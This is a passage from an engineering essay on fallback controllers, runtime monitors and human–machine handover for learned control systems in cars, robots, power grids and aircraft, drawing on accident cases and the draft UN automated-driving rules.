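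Bansal and colleagues' formulas show how much this can matter. Suppose both learned functions have failed. Suppose also that the lane error alone causes an accident 10% of the time, an uncorrected missed obstacle causes one 90% of the time, and the lane error misleads the safety layer half the time. The probability of an accident is then 10% with Perception Simplex, about 51% with Synergistic Simplex and 91% with no safety layer. Bansal and colleagues call the added risk marginal, but that is true only if lane errors rarely mislead the safety layer or the two functions rarely fail together. In their test system, both functions use the same camera and lidar data, so heavy spray could make both fail at once.

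## Does the fallback controller have to be non-learned?

Most of the fallback controllers described so far were conventional, such as full braking in a straight line or a written path-following law for a delivery robot. Many engineers would make this a requirement. Their argument rests on five claims:

1. Nobody can verify the learned controller to the level that the emergency function needs.
2. Engineers can verify a simpler, non-learned controller to that level.
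3. The simpler controller is good enough for the emergency.
4. The monitor transfers authority in time.
5. The learned controller and the fallback do not fail together.

If all five are true, a conventional fallback makes the system acceptably safe. A strict requirement is justified only if nothing else would do so, and that doesn't follow from the five. Each of the five is also true of only some systems.

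### "Non-learned" and "verified" are different properties

The claim that nobody can verify a learned controller is true today of large networks that read camera images, but it is much weaker for networks the size of those in ACAS Xu, because current tools can settle every query about them in minutes. The specification for such a network may still be wrong, but a written rule has the same problem.

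Conventional code can also be hard to verify. MCAS had no learned components, and its designers still misjudged it. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (Zhang, 2026) describes a learned grid controller whose fallback is an optimisation program that chooses whole-number settings for transformers and capacitors along with continuous power outputs. The running time of such a program can vary greatly between cases. An engineer might well find it easier to verify a network with 300 neurons than to prove that this program always finishes in time with a usable answer. A rule against learned fallbacks therefore uses "non-learned" as a rough substitute for "verified", and the two sometimes differ.

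Some engineers would go further and certify the learned controller without a fallback. Their best argument is that a given failure rate means the same thing whether or not the component was learned. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), which presents a method for cars that drive themselves but may ask a person to take over, finds that its statistical methods largely apply to both learned and non-learned components. It recommends additional care with learned components mainly because of overfitting, where a network does well on the data its developers used and worse on new data. With a single controller, there is also no switching rule to get wrong and no second controller to interrupt a manoeuvre that was about to succeed.

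### When a fallback helps and when it does harm

Whether that argument succeeds depends on four probabilities:

- p, the chance that the learned controller, left alone, would fail in an emergency;
- m, the chance that the monitor misses such a failure or notices it too late;
- s, the chance that the monitor switches needlessly when the learned controller would have succeeded;
- f, the chance that the fallback fails once it has control.

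An accident can then happen in three ways. The learned controller fails and the monitor misses it, or the monitor switches correctly but the fallback fails, or the monitor switches needlessly and the fallback fails. Adding the three gives the failure probability of the whole system:

P = p[m + (1 − m)f] + (1 − p)sf

Suppose m is 0.02, f is 0.01 and s is 0.10. If the learned controller fails in one emergency in 20 (p = 0.05), real failures contribute about 0.0015 to P and needless switches about 0.0009. The total is about 0.0024, so the fallback makes the system roughly twenty times safer.

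The benefit shrinks as the learned controller improves, because the accidents caused by needless switches remain. The system is better off without the fallback once p falls below

sf / [(1 − m)(1 − f) + sf]

which is about 0.001 here, or roughly s times f. To show that p is that low, a manufacturer needs about 3,000 failure-free demands, which would take the 200 robots in the earlier example 75 years and the 150,000 cars five weeks. So the carmaker could one day have good grounds for removing the fallback, but the robot maker never will.

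Making the monitor more tolerant is a better option even for the carmaker. The table compares the monitor above with one that misses more failures (m = 0.10) but rarely switches needlessly (s = 0.01).

| Learned controller alone (p) | With the sensitive monitor | With the tolerant monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0024 | 0.0055 |
| 0.01 | 0.0013 | 0.0012 |
| 0.001 | 0.0010 | 0.0002 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0010 | 0.0001 |

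With an unproven controller, the sensitive monitor is clearly better. When p is 0.001, the sensitive monitor no longer helps, while the tolerant one still makes the system about five times safer. A monitor can also be too sensitive for an unproven controller. If halving m to 0.01 raises s to 0.30, P increases from 0.0024 to 0.0038.

Of these figures, m is the hardest to measure. To show by testing alone that m is below 0.02, the monitor has to catch 149 failures in a row. A controller that fails once in 20 emergencies needs about 3,000 emergencies to produce that many failures. The fallback therefore saves testing only if engineers can establish m by analysing the monitor's code or by provoking failures on purpose, as the researchers did with the delivery robot. This is the strongest practical reason for keeping the monitor and the fallback simple.

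Switching to the fallback also limits the evidence about the learned controller. In 1,000 emergencies with p at 0.05, the sensitive monitor switches about 144 times, 49 times correctly and 95 times needlessly. The manufacturer cannot observe what the learned controller would have done after a switch, so it cannot simply count those 95 cases as successes. Simulation can estimate what would have happened, with its usual weaknesses.

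### When one fault defeats every layer

The formula assumes that m and f are the same however hard the emergency is. In practice, an emergency that the learned controller fails to handle is likely to be difficult, and the fallback has to start from whatever position the learned controller left the machine in. If f is 0.05 after a genuine failure and 0.01 after a needless switch, P rises from 0.0024 to 0.0044.

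Common-cause failures have a larger effect. Suppose the learned controller still fails in one emergency out of 20, but some of these failures come from a fault that also makes the monitor and the fallback fail, such as spray on the only camera.

| Share of the learned controller's failures with a shared cause | Failure probability of the whole system | Improvement over the learned controller alone |
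|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0024 | 20 times |
| 2% | 0.0034 | 15 times |
| 10% | 0.0073 | 7 times |
| 20% | 0.0121 | 4 times |
| 50% | 0.0267 | 2 times |

If a fifth of the failures have a shared cause, those failures alone contribute 0.01 to P. Even a perfect monitor and a perfect fallback could not bring P below 0.01, so the designer should spend any additional money on a second kind of sensor rather than on a better fallback.

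The same reasoning is the best argument against learned fallbacks. Suppose a designer trains a second network on the same data as the first. It fails in only 1% of the emergencies that the first network handles well, but in 30% of those where the first network fails, because the training data included nothing like them. With the sensitive monitor, P is then about 0.017. With a crude written rule that fails in 5% of all emergencies, regardless of how the first network does, P is about 0.008. The rule is worse than the second network in most emergencies, but it is the better fallback because it fails less often when the first network has failed.

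The nuclear industry has dealt with this problem in conventional software for decades. Running identical copies of a program protects a plant against broken hardware but not against an error in the program, because every copy contains the error. According to Grosvenor and colleagues, operating experience with digital control equipment in nuclear plants suggests that such errors are the main common-cause concern, and the established defence is design diversity. Since 1993, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has asked applicants to show that a plant could cope if a common software fault disabled its digital protection system.

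Designers can make two networks more diverse by using separate teams, training data, sensors and ways of posing the problem. But as with the separately written programs that Butler and Finelli analyzed, testing cannot confirm that very rare failures are independent. A hand-written rule differs more from a network than a second network does, because it isn't learned from data, but a fault in a sensor they share can still affect both.

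### Emergencies without an off switch: the power grid

A simple fallback controller is easiest to defend for a machine that can stop. A power grid cannot stop, and switching off customers to relieve it may cut power to homes and hospitals, so its fallback has to keep operating the grid reasonably well.

Meng, Xu and Zhu (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Multi-Stage Cascading Failure Mitigation*, studied cascading failures, in which the loss of one power line overloads others until large parts of the grid go down. Their simulated grid loses lines in up to three stages, as in an earthquake followed by aftershocks, and at each stage a controller sets the output of every generator. They trained a neural network as the controller through trial and error (reinforcement learning) and compared it with three strategies that need no training. They used two test grids, a smaller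 one with 14 connection points and 5 generators and a larger one with 118 connection points and 54 generators.

| Controller | Runs won, smaller grid | Runs won, larger grid |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | 95.5% | 97.8% |
| All generators at half power | 85.6% | 97.0% |
| All generators at full power | 93.3% | 8.4% |
| Random output | 52.0% | 51.7% |

On the larger grid, the half-power rule does almost as well as the network. The difference is 0.8 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance with 1,000 test runs per controller. On the smaller grid, the half-power rule loses about three times as many runs as the network. The full-power rule comes close to the network there, but it would do very badly on the larger grid.

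A very simple rule can be a good fallback, but only on a grid that suits it. An engineer can simulate a grid beforehand to find out which rule suits it, and could probably find a better one by trying settings between half and full power, which the study did not test. Meng and colleagues mention that most of the network's actions were similar. The network may have learned little more than a good constant setting for each grid. If so, the experiment provides little evidence about how much a learned controller could add.

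Win rates also don't show how often the rule wins the runs that the network loses, which is the figure a fallback designer needs most. Suppose the half-power rule is the fallback for the network on the larger grid, and the sensitive monitor chooses between them at the start of each run. The network alone loses 2.2% of runs. The combination would lose about 0.4% if the two controllers' losses were unrelated, but about 2.3% if the rule lost every run that the network loses. The true figure is presumably in between, and researchers could determine it by publishing results for individual runs.

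Topology control is harder to do with a simple rule. Here the operator relieves an overloaded line by changing how lines, generators and customers connect inside a substation. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025), which presents a set of test problems built with European grid operators, reports that a single substation can have more than 65,000 configurations and that no practical method finds the best one for a large grid. Human operators rely on what has worked before. This favours learned controllers, but the paper also gives evidence for simple rules. When the researchers added two of the operators' habits, leaving a healthy grid alone and reconnecting lines when possible, every learning method they tested improved drastically.

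Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, tested what happens when the fallback is to do nothing. A conventional program, the shield, simulates each action that the network proposes one step ahead. If the action would load any line to more than 98% of its limit, the shield blocks it and the grid stays as it is. Malik knocked out a line in a 14-point grid and measured how long the grid survived, up to a maximum of 200 steps, over 20 runs:

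| Controller | Average steps survived | Average peak line load | Actions blocked per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 50 | 121% | 0 |
| Network with shield | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Two-level controller with shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

The shield tripled the survival time, so doing nothing was often better than the network's chosen action. But doing nothing was still not a safe state. The average peak load remained above 100%, because blocking a harmful action cannot relieve a line that is already overloaded. Only the two-level controller, whose upper level chooses broader goals for the grid, survived every run. The shield blocked about one of its actions every four runs, so most of the improvement probably came from better control rather than the shield. Malik did not run the two-level controller without its shield in this test, which would have shown how much the shield contributed.

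On a 118-point grid that none of the controllers had trained on, every version survived all 200 steps, including the network without the shield. Adding the shield to that network blocked about 19 actions per run and raised the peak load slightly, from 88% to 91%. In terms of the formula, these were needless switches. The study is weak evidence because the runs are few and short, the paper is inconsistent about what replaces a blocked action, and a drafting note about missing figures is still in the text. Its results are plausible mainly because they match the formula's prediction of a large gain for a poor controller and none for a good one.

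Zhang's experiment concerns the claim that the monitor transfers authority in time, and its monitor is itself learned. Several networks estimate how well the proposed action will turn out. When their estimates differ strongly, the monitor treats the situation as unfamiliar and gives control to the optimisation program. Zhang set the threshold using situations in which the learned controller was known to do badly. When the threshold missed 10% of these situations, the fallback ran in 76% of the test episodes and removed 94% of the excess cost from violated grid limits in the critical situations. When it missed 20%, the fallback ran in 62% of episodes and removed 88% of that cost.

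Keeping the miss rate low can mean handing over in three episodes out of four, which leaves the learned controller with little authority. These figures do not separate necessary transfers from needless ones. The networks' disagreement was only moderately correlated with the harm that followed (a rank correlation of 0.46, where 1 is perfect). Because raw scores are not comparable between trained models, the operator has to recalibrate the monitor after every retraining. A conventional monitor that checks predicted line loads against fixed limits does not need this recalibration.

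### The Cruise collision

A simple fallback manoeuvre can also be sensible in most cases and badly wrong in one. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw them into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked hard but still hit the pedestrian, then stopped. It then started moving again and dragged the pedestrian, trapped underneath, for about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

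The law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent investigated the collision for the companies and published their reports in January 2024. According to the reports, the software mistook the frontal impact for a side collision, and the designers had designed the car to pull over out of traffic after a side collision. Pulling over reduces the risk in most minor collisions, because a car stopped in a traffic lane is a danger to itself and others. Exponent also found that one of the taxi's side cameras showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs the whole time. The software briefly detected the legs but never identified or tracked them as belonging to a person.

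Replacing the learned code in the pull-over manoeuvre with hand-written code would not have helped. Given the same wrong description of the collision, even a perfectly verified manoeuvre would have dragged the pedestrian just as far. The third and fifth claims in the argument failed together because the manoeuvre was wrong for the situation and the component that chose it relied on the same wrong description.

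A fallback that relies on fewer assumptions would have helped. Pulling over is safe only if the way is clear, nobody is under the car and the steering works. Staying put requires none of this, though other traffic must be able to stop. In November 2023 Cruise recalled all 950 of its driverless cars and changed the software so that they would stay put after this kind of collision. Cruise estimated that without the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Few test programmes would have found the problem, but a designer who checked the assumptions behind each possible fallback might have.

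However, stopping is not the right fallback everywhere. It needs the least knowledge, but it can leave a car that is unsure what it has hit standing on a level crossing. The designer can reduce the problem by ranking the fallbacks and letting the car use a more demanding one only when it has positive evidence for every assumption behind the manoeuvre. After a collision, that would include evidence that the space under and around the car is empty.

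### A learned fallback with a checked plan

One alternative to a non-learned fallback is to verify each of the fallback's plans while the machine is running, instead of verifying the fallback itself beforehand. In 2021, Usama Mehmood and colleagues at Stony Brook University proposed such a design, *Black-Box Simplex*, in which both the main controller and the fallback may be unverified neural networks.

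In the car, it could work like this. Ten times a second:

1. The main controller proposes a command for the next tenth of a second.
2. The fallback network proposes a complete plan for what the car should do after that, such as braking while swerving onto the hard shoulder and stopping there.
3. A conventional checker calculates every position that the car could reach if it carried out the command and then the plan. It accepts the pair only if the car hits nothing on the way and ends in a safe state.
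4. If the checker accepts, the car carries out the command and stores the plan. If not, the car discards both and carries out the plan stored in the previous round.

The safety argument is a proof by induction. The car starts with a plan that the checker has accepted. In each later round it either gets a new accepted plan or continues with the old one, which the checker had already found safe from exactly this point. The car therefore always has a safe plan, however bad the networks are.

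In ordinary Simplex, a bad fallback causes accidents. In this design, the checker rejects a bad fallback network's plans, so the car interrupts the main controller too often, which raises s but not f. The only remaining contribution to f is the chance that the checker, or its model of the car, is wrong. Mehmood and colleagues tested the design in simulation with groups of F-16 fighter aircraft. Neural networks kept the aircraft from colliding, although the networks occasionally gave unsafe commands.

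The approach works because checking a plan is much easier than finding one. No written rule is likely to find the best combination of braking and steering when a lorry pulls out 20 metres ahead, but a fairly simple program can check whether a particular swerve clears the lorry and ends in an empty lane.

A related design simulates the learned fallback instead of checking a stored plan. Before each command takes effect, a filter simulates what would happen if the fallback network took over afterwards, and allows the command only if the simulated machine stays safe. Researchers at Princeton University and Google DeepMind built a version for four-legged robots called a gameplay filter, in which a second network acts as an opponent and tries to push the simulated robot over. Describing the robot's state takes 36 numbers, far too many to calculate a recoverable set by the usual methods. Simulation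 gives a weaker guarantee, because the filter can accept a command it should have blocked if the opponent network fails to find the most dangerous push.

Both designs depend heavily on the model. A checker that used the delivery robot's equations, which left out wheel slip, would have accepted the same bad plans. A stored plan that assumed dry tarmac is no longer safe if the road is wet. A checker that always assumes the worst grip will reject many good plans. A checker that sometimes accepts an unsafe plan is also vulnerable to the repeated proposals that Wan and colleagues describe.

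The check also has to finish in time. Calculating every reachable position in a tenth of a second is realistic for a car on a road with one obstacle, but much less realistic in dense traffic, where the checker has to allow for everything the other drivers might do. Power grids pose a different problem, because every accepted plan must end in a state that is safe indefinitely, and a grid in an emergency may not have one. A one-step simulation like Malik's is much faster, but it cannot guarantee that the next step will also have a safe action.

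Black-Box Simplex shows that the fallback can be learned if a verified checker approves every plan before the machine relies on it. The whole safety argument then depends on the checker, which must itself be non-learned. A learned fallback without such a checker is much harder to defend, especially if its developers trained it on the same data as the main controller.

### What standards bodies and nuclear regulators say

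The international standards bodies ISO and IEC took a similarly permissive position in *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024). Functional safety is the branch of engineering concerned with systems that must work correctly to prevent harm, such as emergency stops. The document is a technical report, so it provides information but sets no binding requirements.

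*Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), which the Bureau of Indian Standards publishes as an identical national edition, describes three architectures for a system with a learned component. The first adds a non-AI back-up, which may be another controller or a way to switch off the power. In the second, a supervisor restricts the component to a safe set of actions. In the third, several learned components vote. According to a note, using one of the three is sufficient. The monitor that triggers the back-up may also use AI, if the designer can justify that it is independent enough of the component it monitors.

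An earlier draft was stricter. The slides *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, November 2022) presented voting between learned components as the choice when neither a non-AI back-up nor known limits exist. The published text lists voting as an equal alternative. That seems a step in the wrong direction, because voting networks are the most exposed to common-cause failures.

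The classification scheme in TR 5469 is more demanding than that list suggests. It sorts AI components by what they do and how well engineers can assure them. Even a component that makes decisions inside a safety function is acceptable in principle if existing safety standards, with or without additional methods, can provide the necessary assurance. But if no known method can assure a component, the scheme allows it only outside the safety function, and separated well enough that it cannot affect that function. The safety function must then in effect be non-AI, unless engineers can find another way to assure the component.

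"Cannot affect it" is a hard condition to meet. The scheme's example of an AI component that indirectly affects a safety function is one that changes how often the function has to act. A learned driver would fit that description if it got into more emergencies than a human driver, even with no access to the emergency brake.

*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (October 2026) describes a cautious design. AI shows operators how leaking hydrogen is likely to spread, while an independent emergency shutdown system runs on conventional safety hardware and does not depend on the predictions. This design is easy to recommend for a hydrogen plant, where shutting down is usually safe, but it would be less useful to a grid operator.

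ISO and IEC are turning the report into a technical specification, TS 22440, which will contain requirements. The specification will cover both AI within safety functions and non-AI safety functions that protect a system using AI, according to *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body DIN's project page for the first part. The scope therefore allows for learned safety functions, although the requirements may make them hard to approve. The comment period for the draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains the examples, closed in April 2026, and the specification was still a draft that autumn.

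Nuclear regulators appear to be more cautious. According to Grosvenor and colleagues, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects physics-based models in the roles that matter most for safety, in a 2024 assessment of gaps in its guidance. It lists four problems with learned models: conditions that differ from the training data, opacity, rare inputs, and no reliable way to tell whether a test result is correct. However, in a rule it proposed in 2026 for very small reactors, the Commission anticipates that some will operate autonomously. Grosvenor and colleagues, whose company sells a system with validated physics in the deciding role, write that nuclear guidance "now requires this pattern". That is too strong, since a gap assessment and a proposed rule do not yet require anything.

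An engineer who uses AI in a safety function today would have to explain after an accident why they took that risk. At some point, an engineer might instead have to explain why they did not use AI that would have prevented the accident. Michael Kindermann, head of functional safety at the sensor manufacturer Pepperl+Fuchs, described the mood among the people working on TS 22440 this way in a message to a mailing list (Kindermann, 2025, *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*). Some of his colleagues think the second situation will never arise, and others think it already has for simple applications with few inputs.

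## Handover between machines and people

Engineers can measure how long one controller takes to replace another and build that delay into the switching rule. People are much less predictable. One driver takes over in two seconds and another in twenty, and either may hold the wheel without yet knowing what is wrong. A complete handover rule involving a person therefore has to specify seven things:

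- what triggers the handover;
- who holds authority at each moment, including while the system waits;
- what the system tells the receiver;
- how it checks that the receiver is ready;
- how the receiver confirms acceptance;
- how long the system waits;
- what it does if nobody responds.

Suppose a car's automated system may drive only on motorways. The car is travelling at 20 metres per second, and the motorway ends in 1,000 metres. The system asks the driver to take over and gives the reason, but keeps control until the driver accepts by holding the wheel and pressing a button. A camera checks that the driver is looking at the road. After 20 seconds, the car has covered 400 metres. If the driver has still not accepted, the car must stop. Stopping gently, at 2 metres per second squared, takes another 100 metres, which leaves 500 metres to find a place on the hard shoulder.

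In their joint report on automated vehicles, the Scottish Law Commission and its counterpart for England and Wales discuss the need for a clear signal that reaches more than one of the driver's senses and for enough time for the driver to understand the situation. They also discuss the consequences of failing to take over.

### When the machine takes over from the person

A machine that takes over in an emergency often can't wait for the person to agree, because the person may be unconscious. Fighter pilots sometimes black out in hard turns, when the acceleration drains blood from the brain. Others fly into the ground because they are disoriented or busy with something else. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which entered service on American F-16s in 2014, is designed for both cases. It has no learned components.

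Auto GCAS continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it started to recover now, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. It always recovers by rolling the wings level and then pulling up at about 5 g. Suppose an aircraft is diving at 250 metres per second, 30 degrees below the horizontal, losing 125 metres of height every second. It loses about another 210 metres during the pull-up. If it first has to roll upright for two seconds, it loses a further 250 metres. The recovery must then start at least 460 metres above the ground, plus a margin for errors in the map and the aircraft's position.

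Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, so a system with a generous margin would keep pulling them away from targets, and they would soon switch it off. The designers therefore put doing no harm first, not impeding the pilot second and avoiding collisions third. In flight tests, pilots flew towards terrain to establish when they would want to pull up themselves. The designers concluded that an activation would rarely bother a pilot if it came within about a second and a half of the last possible moment. In the example dive, that is about 190 metres of height.

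Before Auto GCAS activates, it shows two chevrons on the pilot's head-up display, which move towards each other and meet when the recovery begins. The pilot can interrupt the recovery with a switch on the control stick, or pull harder than the system does. The pilot regains control once the aircraft's path clears the terrain. If the pilot is still unconscious and the aircraft dives again, the system can reactivate. Repeated activation was a deadly feature of MCAS, but each activation of Auto GCAS moves the aircraft away from the ground, and the pilot can stop it immediately.

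In 2016 a trainee flying an F-16 over Arizona blacked out in a turn of more than 8 g, and the aircraft went into a steep dive at full power. The instructor, in another aircraft, repeatedly radioed the trainee to recover. Auto GCAS began to pull up just as the trainee was regaining consciousness and starting to pull up too. A rule requiring the pilot to accept or decline the takeover would have failed here.

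By early 2019 the US Air Force had credited Auto GCAS with saving eight pilots and seven aircraft, and its developers had begun to integrate it into the F-35. The record is impressive, but it is limited evidence of reliability. Seven successes and no failures would only put the failure probability below about 35%, and a list of saves leaves out any emergency in which the system failed. Most of the confidence in Auto GCAS therefore has to come from flight tests and from code that engineers can inspect.

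A learned recovery would make the timing harder. A neural network might find a quicker way out of a dive than rolling level and pulling up at 5 g, but the system has to predict how much height the recovery will lose. If engineers can guarantee only that the network will lose between 200 and 400 metres, the system must allow for 400. In the example dive, it must therefore activate 1.6 seconds earlier, which is more than the 1.5 seconds that pilots tolerate. An unverified controller may perform better on average and still be more of a nuisance to pilots.

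### When the person takes over from the machine

In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019), Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues combined 129 studies of how quickly drivers take control back from an automated car. Most of the studies used simulators. The mean takeover time was about 2.7 seconds, but the averages of individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers responded faster in urgent situations and more slowly when they were holding a phone or tablet.

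*Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) measured how long drivers take to resume control when there is no danger ahead and no deadline. The 26 participants sat in a simulated car that drove itself along a motorway at 70 miles per hour and occasionally prompted them to take over. The median time was about 4.6 seconds when participants had nothing else to do and 6.1 seconds when they were reading a magazine. The slowest response took 25.7 seconds. If a designer set the waiting time at the median, half the drivers would respond too late, and a sample of 26 is too small to estimate how long the slowest driver in a thousand would take.

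In a simulator study, *"Take over!" How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?* (2013), Christian Gold and colleagues gave 32 drivers either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle. With five seconds, drivers decided sooner, but their reactions were generally worse.

A driver who has touched the controls may not yet be controlling the car well. In *Transition to manual* (2014), Natasha Merat and colleagues switched off the automation in a simulator, at regular intervals in some drives and, in others, when drivers had looked away from the road for a certain time. In both cases drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering. A system that measures only the time until a hand touches the wheel would have recorded a successful handover long before that.

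The table converts these times into distances for the car in the earlier examples.

| What the time measures | Time | Distance at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle 40 metres ahead | 2 s | 40 m |
| Mean takeover across 129 studies | 2.7 s | 54 m |
| Median without urgency, no other task | 4.6 s | 91 m |
| Median without urgency, reading | 6.1 s | 121 m |
| A handover that allows ten seconds | 10 s | 200 m |
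| Slowest takeover without urgency | 25.7 s | 515 m |
| Until steering is stable | 35–40 s | 700–800 m |

A person who isn't already watching the road therefore cannot be the fallback for a danger two seconds away. Even in the experiments that mostly found faster responses, the average response comes too late, and the car then needs more distance to brake. The monitor described earlier also leaves too little time for a person to respond. If its sensor detects obstacles 50 metres away and the fallback must brake at 41.5 metres, the car has only 8.5 metres before then, which it covers in 0.4 seconds.

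Handover to a person works for dangers that the machine can predict, such as the end of a motorway, a forecast storm or a slowly failing sensor. The car needs enough distance to wait for the driver and then to stop if the driver does not take over. At 20 metres per second, with a ten-second wait and braking at 3 metres per second squared, it must begin the handover at least 267 metres before the point it must not pass. Ten seconds is also barely enough for the driver. If the driver's steering takes 40 seconds to settle, the system should keep monitoring and be able to help for some time after the driver accepts control.

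A common alternative is to make the driver supervise constantly, so that no long handover is necessary. A driver who is watching the road can react faster than one reading a magazine, but it is difficult to keep drivers watching. According to the introduction to the UN's rules on driver-assistance systems, as published on EUR-Lex, the better a system works, the more drivers trust it and the less they supervise it over time. If a learned system makes a serious mistake only once in several years, its driver has years of experience suggesting that supervision is unnecessary.

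Learned controllers can also fail to trigger a handover. If a network does not detect an overturned lorry, it will not send the driver a request to take over. Its confidence score is not a reliable trigger, because the score may be high even when the network is faulty. Requests from a separate monitor, preferably one with its own sensors, are more reliable, but the monitor will usually detect the lorry too late for a person to act.

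### Air France 447

The loss of Air France Flight 447 shows how a sudden handover can go wrong even with trained professionals. The Airbus A330, which had conventional automation, was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 with 228 people on board. The captain had left the cockpit to rest a few minutes before the speed probes iced up, leaving two co-pilots at the controls.

The autopilot then disconnected, and the aircraft lost its stall protection. One of the co-pilots announced almost at once that they had control. Judged only by whether a pilot took the controls, the handover went very well. But the pilot pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed from 35,000 to nearly 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. The captain came back about a minute and a half after the disconnection. Less than three minutes later, the aircraft hit the sea, killing everyone on board.

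The BEA, the French accident investigation agency, found in its 2012 final report that the co-pilots had received no training in flying manually or handling unreliable speed readings at high altitude. The crew heard the autopilot disconnect and saw a series of fault messages, none of which clearly indicated that the speed readings disagreed. The stall warning later misled them too, because it stopped when the measured speed dropped so low that the computers rejected the angle-of-attack data, and sounded again when the pilot correctly lowered the nose.

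The crew accepted control quickly once the handover was triggered, and almost nothing happened in between. The autopilot did not wait or check whether the crew understood the situation. The handover was immediate for a sensible reason: an autopilot that keeps flying by false speeds may stall or overspeed the aircraft. MCAS showed the danger of letting software keep its authority after a sensor has failed.

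Designers can include modes between full automation and none. The speed readings were invalid for only about a minute, and the instruments that measure the aircraft's attitude still worked. A reduced mode could have held the existing pitch and thrust and kept the wings level without using speed readings. This would probably have kept the aircraft safe during that minute and given the crew time to work out what had happened. As with the choice between pulling over and staying put after a collision, the safest temporary controller is often the one that relies on the fewest measurements. The reduced mode would need limits, because an aircraft that is already climbing steeply or about to stall should not hold its pitch.

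### What the UN rules on automated driving require

The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two sets of rules for automated driving systems at its session of 22 to 26 June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation. They share most of their technical content but differ in legal effect. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that UN Regulation No. 185 will bind the countries that apply it, probably including EU members, Japan and South Korea, while Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template that other countries, including the United States and China, may turn into national law.

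Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. In its formal notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave countries six months to object. If no more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will enter into force when that period ends, at the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had given an earlier estimate, within roughly a month of the vote.

AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* summarises the rules for two kinds of automated driving feature. ADSF-1 relies on a *fallback user*, a person in the car who must resume control when the system prompts them, while ADSF-2 needs no fallback user. Before an ADSF-1 feature transfers control, it must check that the fallback user is ready. If there is no fallback user or they do not respond, the car must bring itself to a *mitigated risk condition*, normally a controlled stop.

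"Mitigated" is a well-chosen word, because a stopped car can still be in danger or endanger others. Canada has proposed an amendment, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, that would add three examples of where a car might stop: in its lane, on the shoulder or in a parking space. These places are far from equally safe. *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a paper on the accompanying guidance by the engineering association SAE, argues that both kinds of feature must aim to stop in a safe location and obey traffic rules when they leave the conditions they were designed for. The presence of a fallback user does not justify a lower standard for either. In April 2026 the drafters postponed part of this question by dropping an explanation of how the two kinds might differ, because, according to a working paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the group had not fully explored the differences.

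The readiness check tests whether the user is "suitably engaged", based on whether they are touching the steering wheel and looking at the area relevant to the driving task. The drafters' guidance divides this area into the windscreen, the side windows, the mirrors and the instrument display. A look at one of these may be enough, depending on the feature and the situation. The check would catch a driver who is asleep or facing backwards, but the steering experiment suggests that it could pass many who cannot yet drive well.

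Another open question is how long the system should wait for the driver to take over. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the technical regulation sets no quantitative performance requirements, so manufacturers will largely have to justify their own times. Under an older rule, UN Regulation No. 157 on automated lane-keeping, the car must wait at least ten seconds after asking the driver to take over before it begins its own stopping manoeuvre, except after a severe failure. A fixed minimum prevents manufacturers from giving drivers only two seconds, but some slow drivers will not yet have taken over when the car starts to stop. That is acceptable as long as the car can stop safely without them.

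Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed a series of amendments in September and October 2026. None is yet part of the rules. Arranged by the parts of a handover rule, the summaries on GlobalAutoRegs show how much the proposers would like to add or clarify:

| Part of the rule | Proposed amendment |
|---|---|
| Trigger | An advance notice to prepare does not count as the start of the handover |
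| Authority | The system keeps safe control until the handover is complete, reduces its control gradually as the driver takes over, and may increase it again if the car responds unsafely |
| Information | A visual signal plus a sound or vibration throughout; the car suspends films and similar activities that it allowed only because it was driving |
| Readiness | The user must be physically able to operate the controls and may look at several relevant areas |
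| Acceptance | The user must have shown an appropriate response to the transfer |
| Waiting time | Warnings grow stronger if the user does not re-engage within the expected time |
| No response | The system cancels the handover and moves to a mitigated risk condition; it does so from the start if there is too little time for a handover |

The amendments on authority and acceptance matter most. They would treat a handover as a process during which the driver shows some ability to drive, and the machine could take back control if the driver fails. That fits the experiments much better than a single moment of transfer, but it creates a period in which the driver and the machine both move the controls, so it needs a rule for conflicting commands. The last amendment would cover the danger two seconds away by requiring a car with too little time for a handover to deal with the danger itself.

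China's mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it also requires a car with a fallback user to perform a risk-reducing manoeuvre if that person does not take over. The major regulators seem to agree that a handover request must not be the final safeguard.

### When the helper is somewhere else

Cars without a fallback user can still get help from people in a control centre. In a working paper for the UN group, which GlobalAutoRegs also summarises, the United Kingdom distinguishes four kinds of remote support. In *remote driving*, a distant person steers and brakes. In *remote assistance*, the person supplies information while the car continues to drive itself. *Remote fleet management* is observation without driving, and *remote termination* disables the automated features until somebody permits them again.

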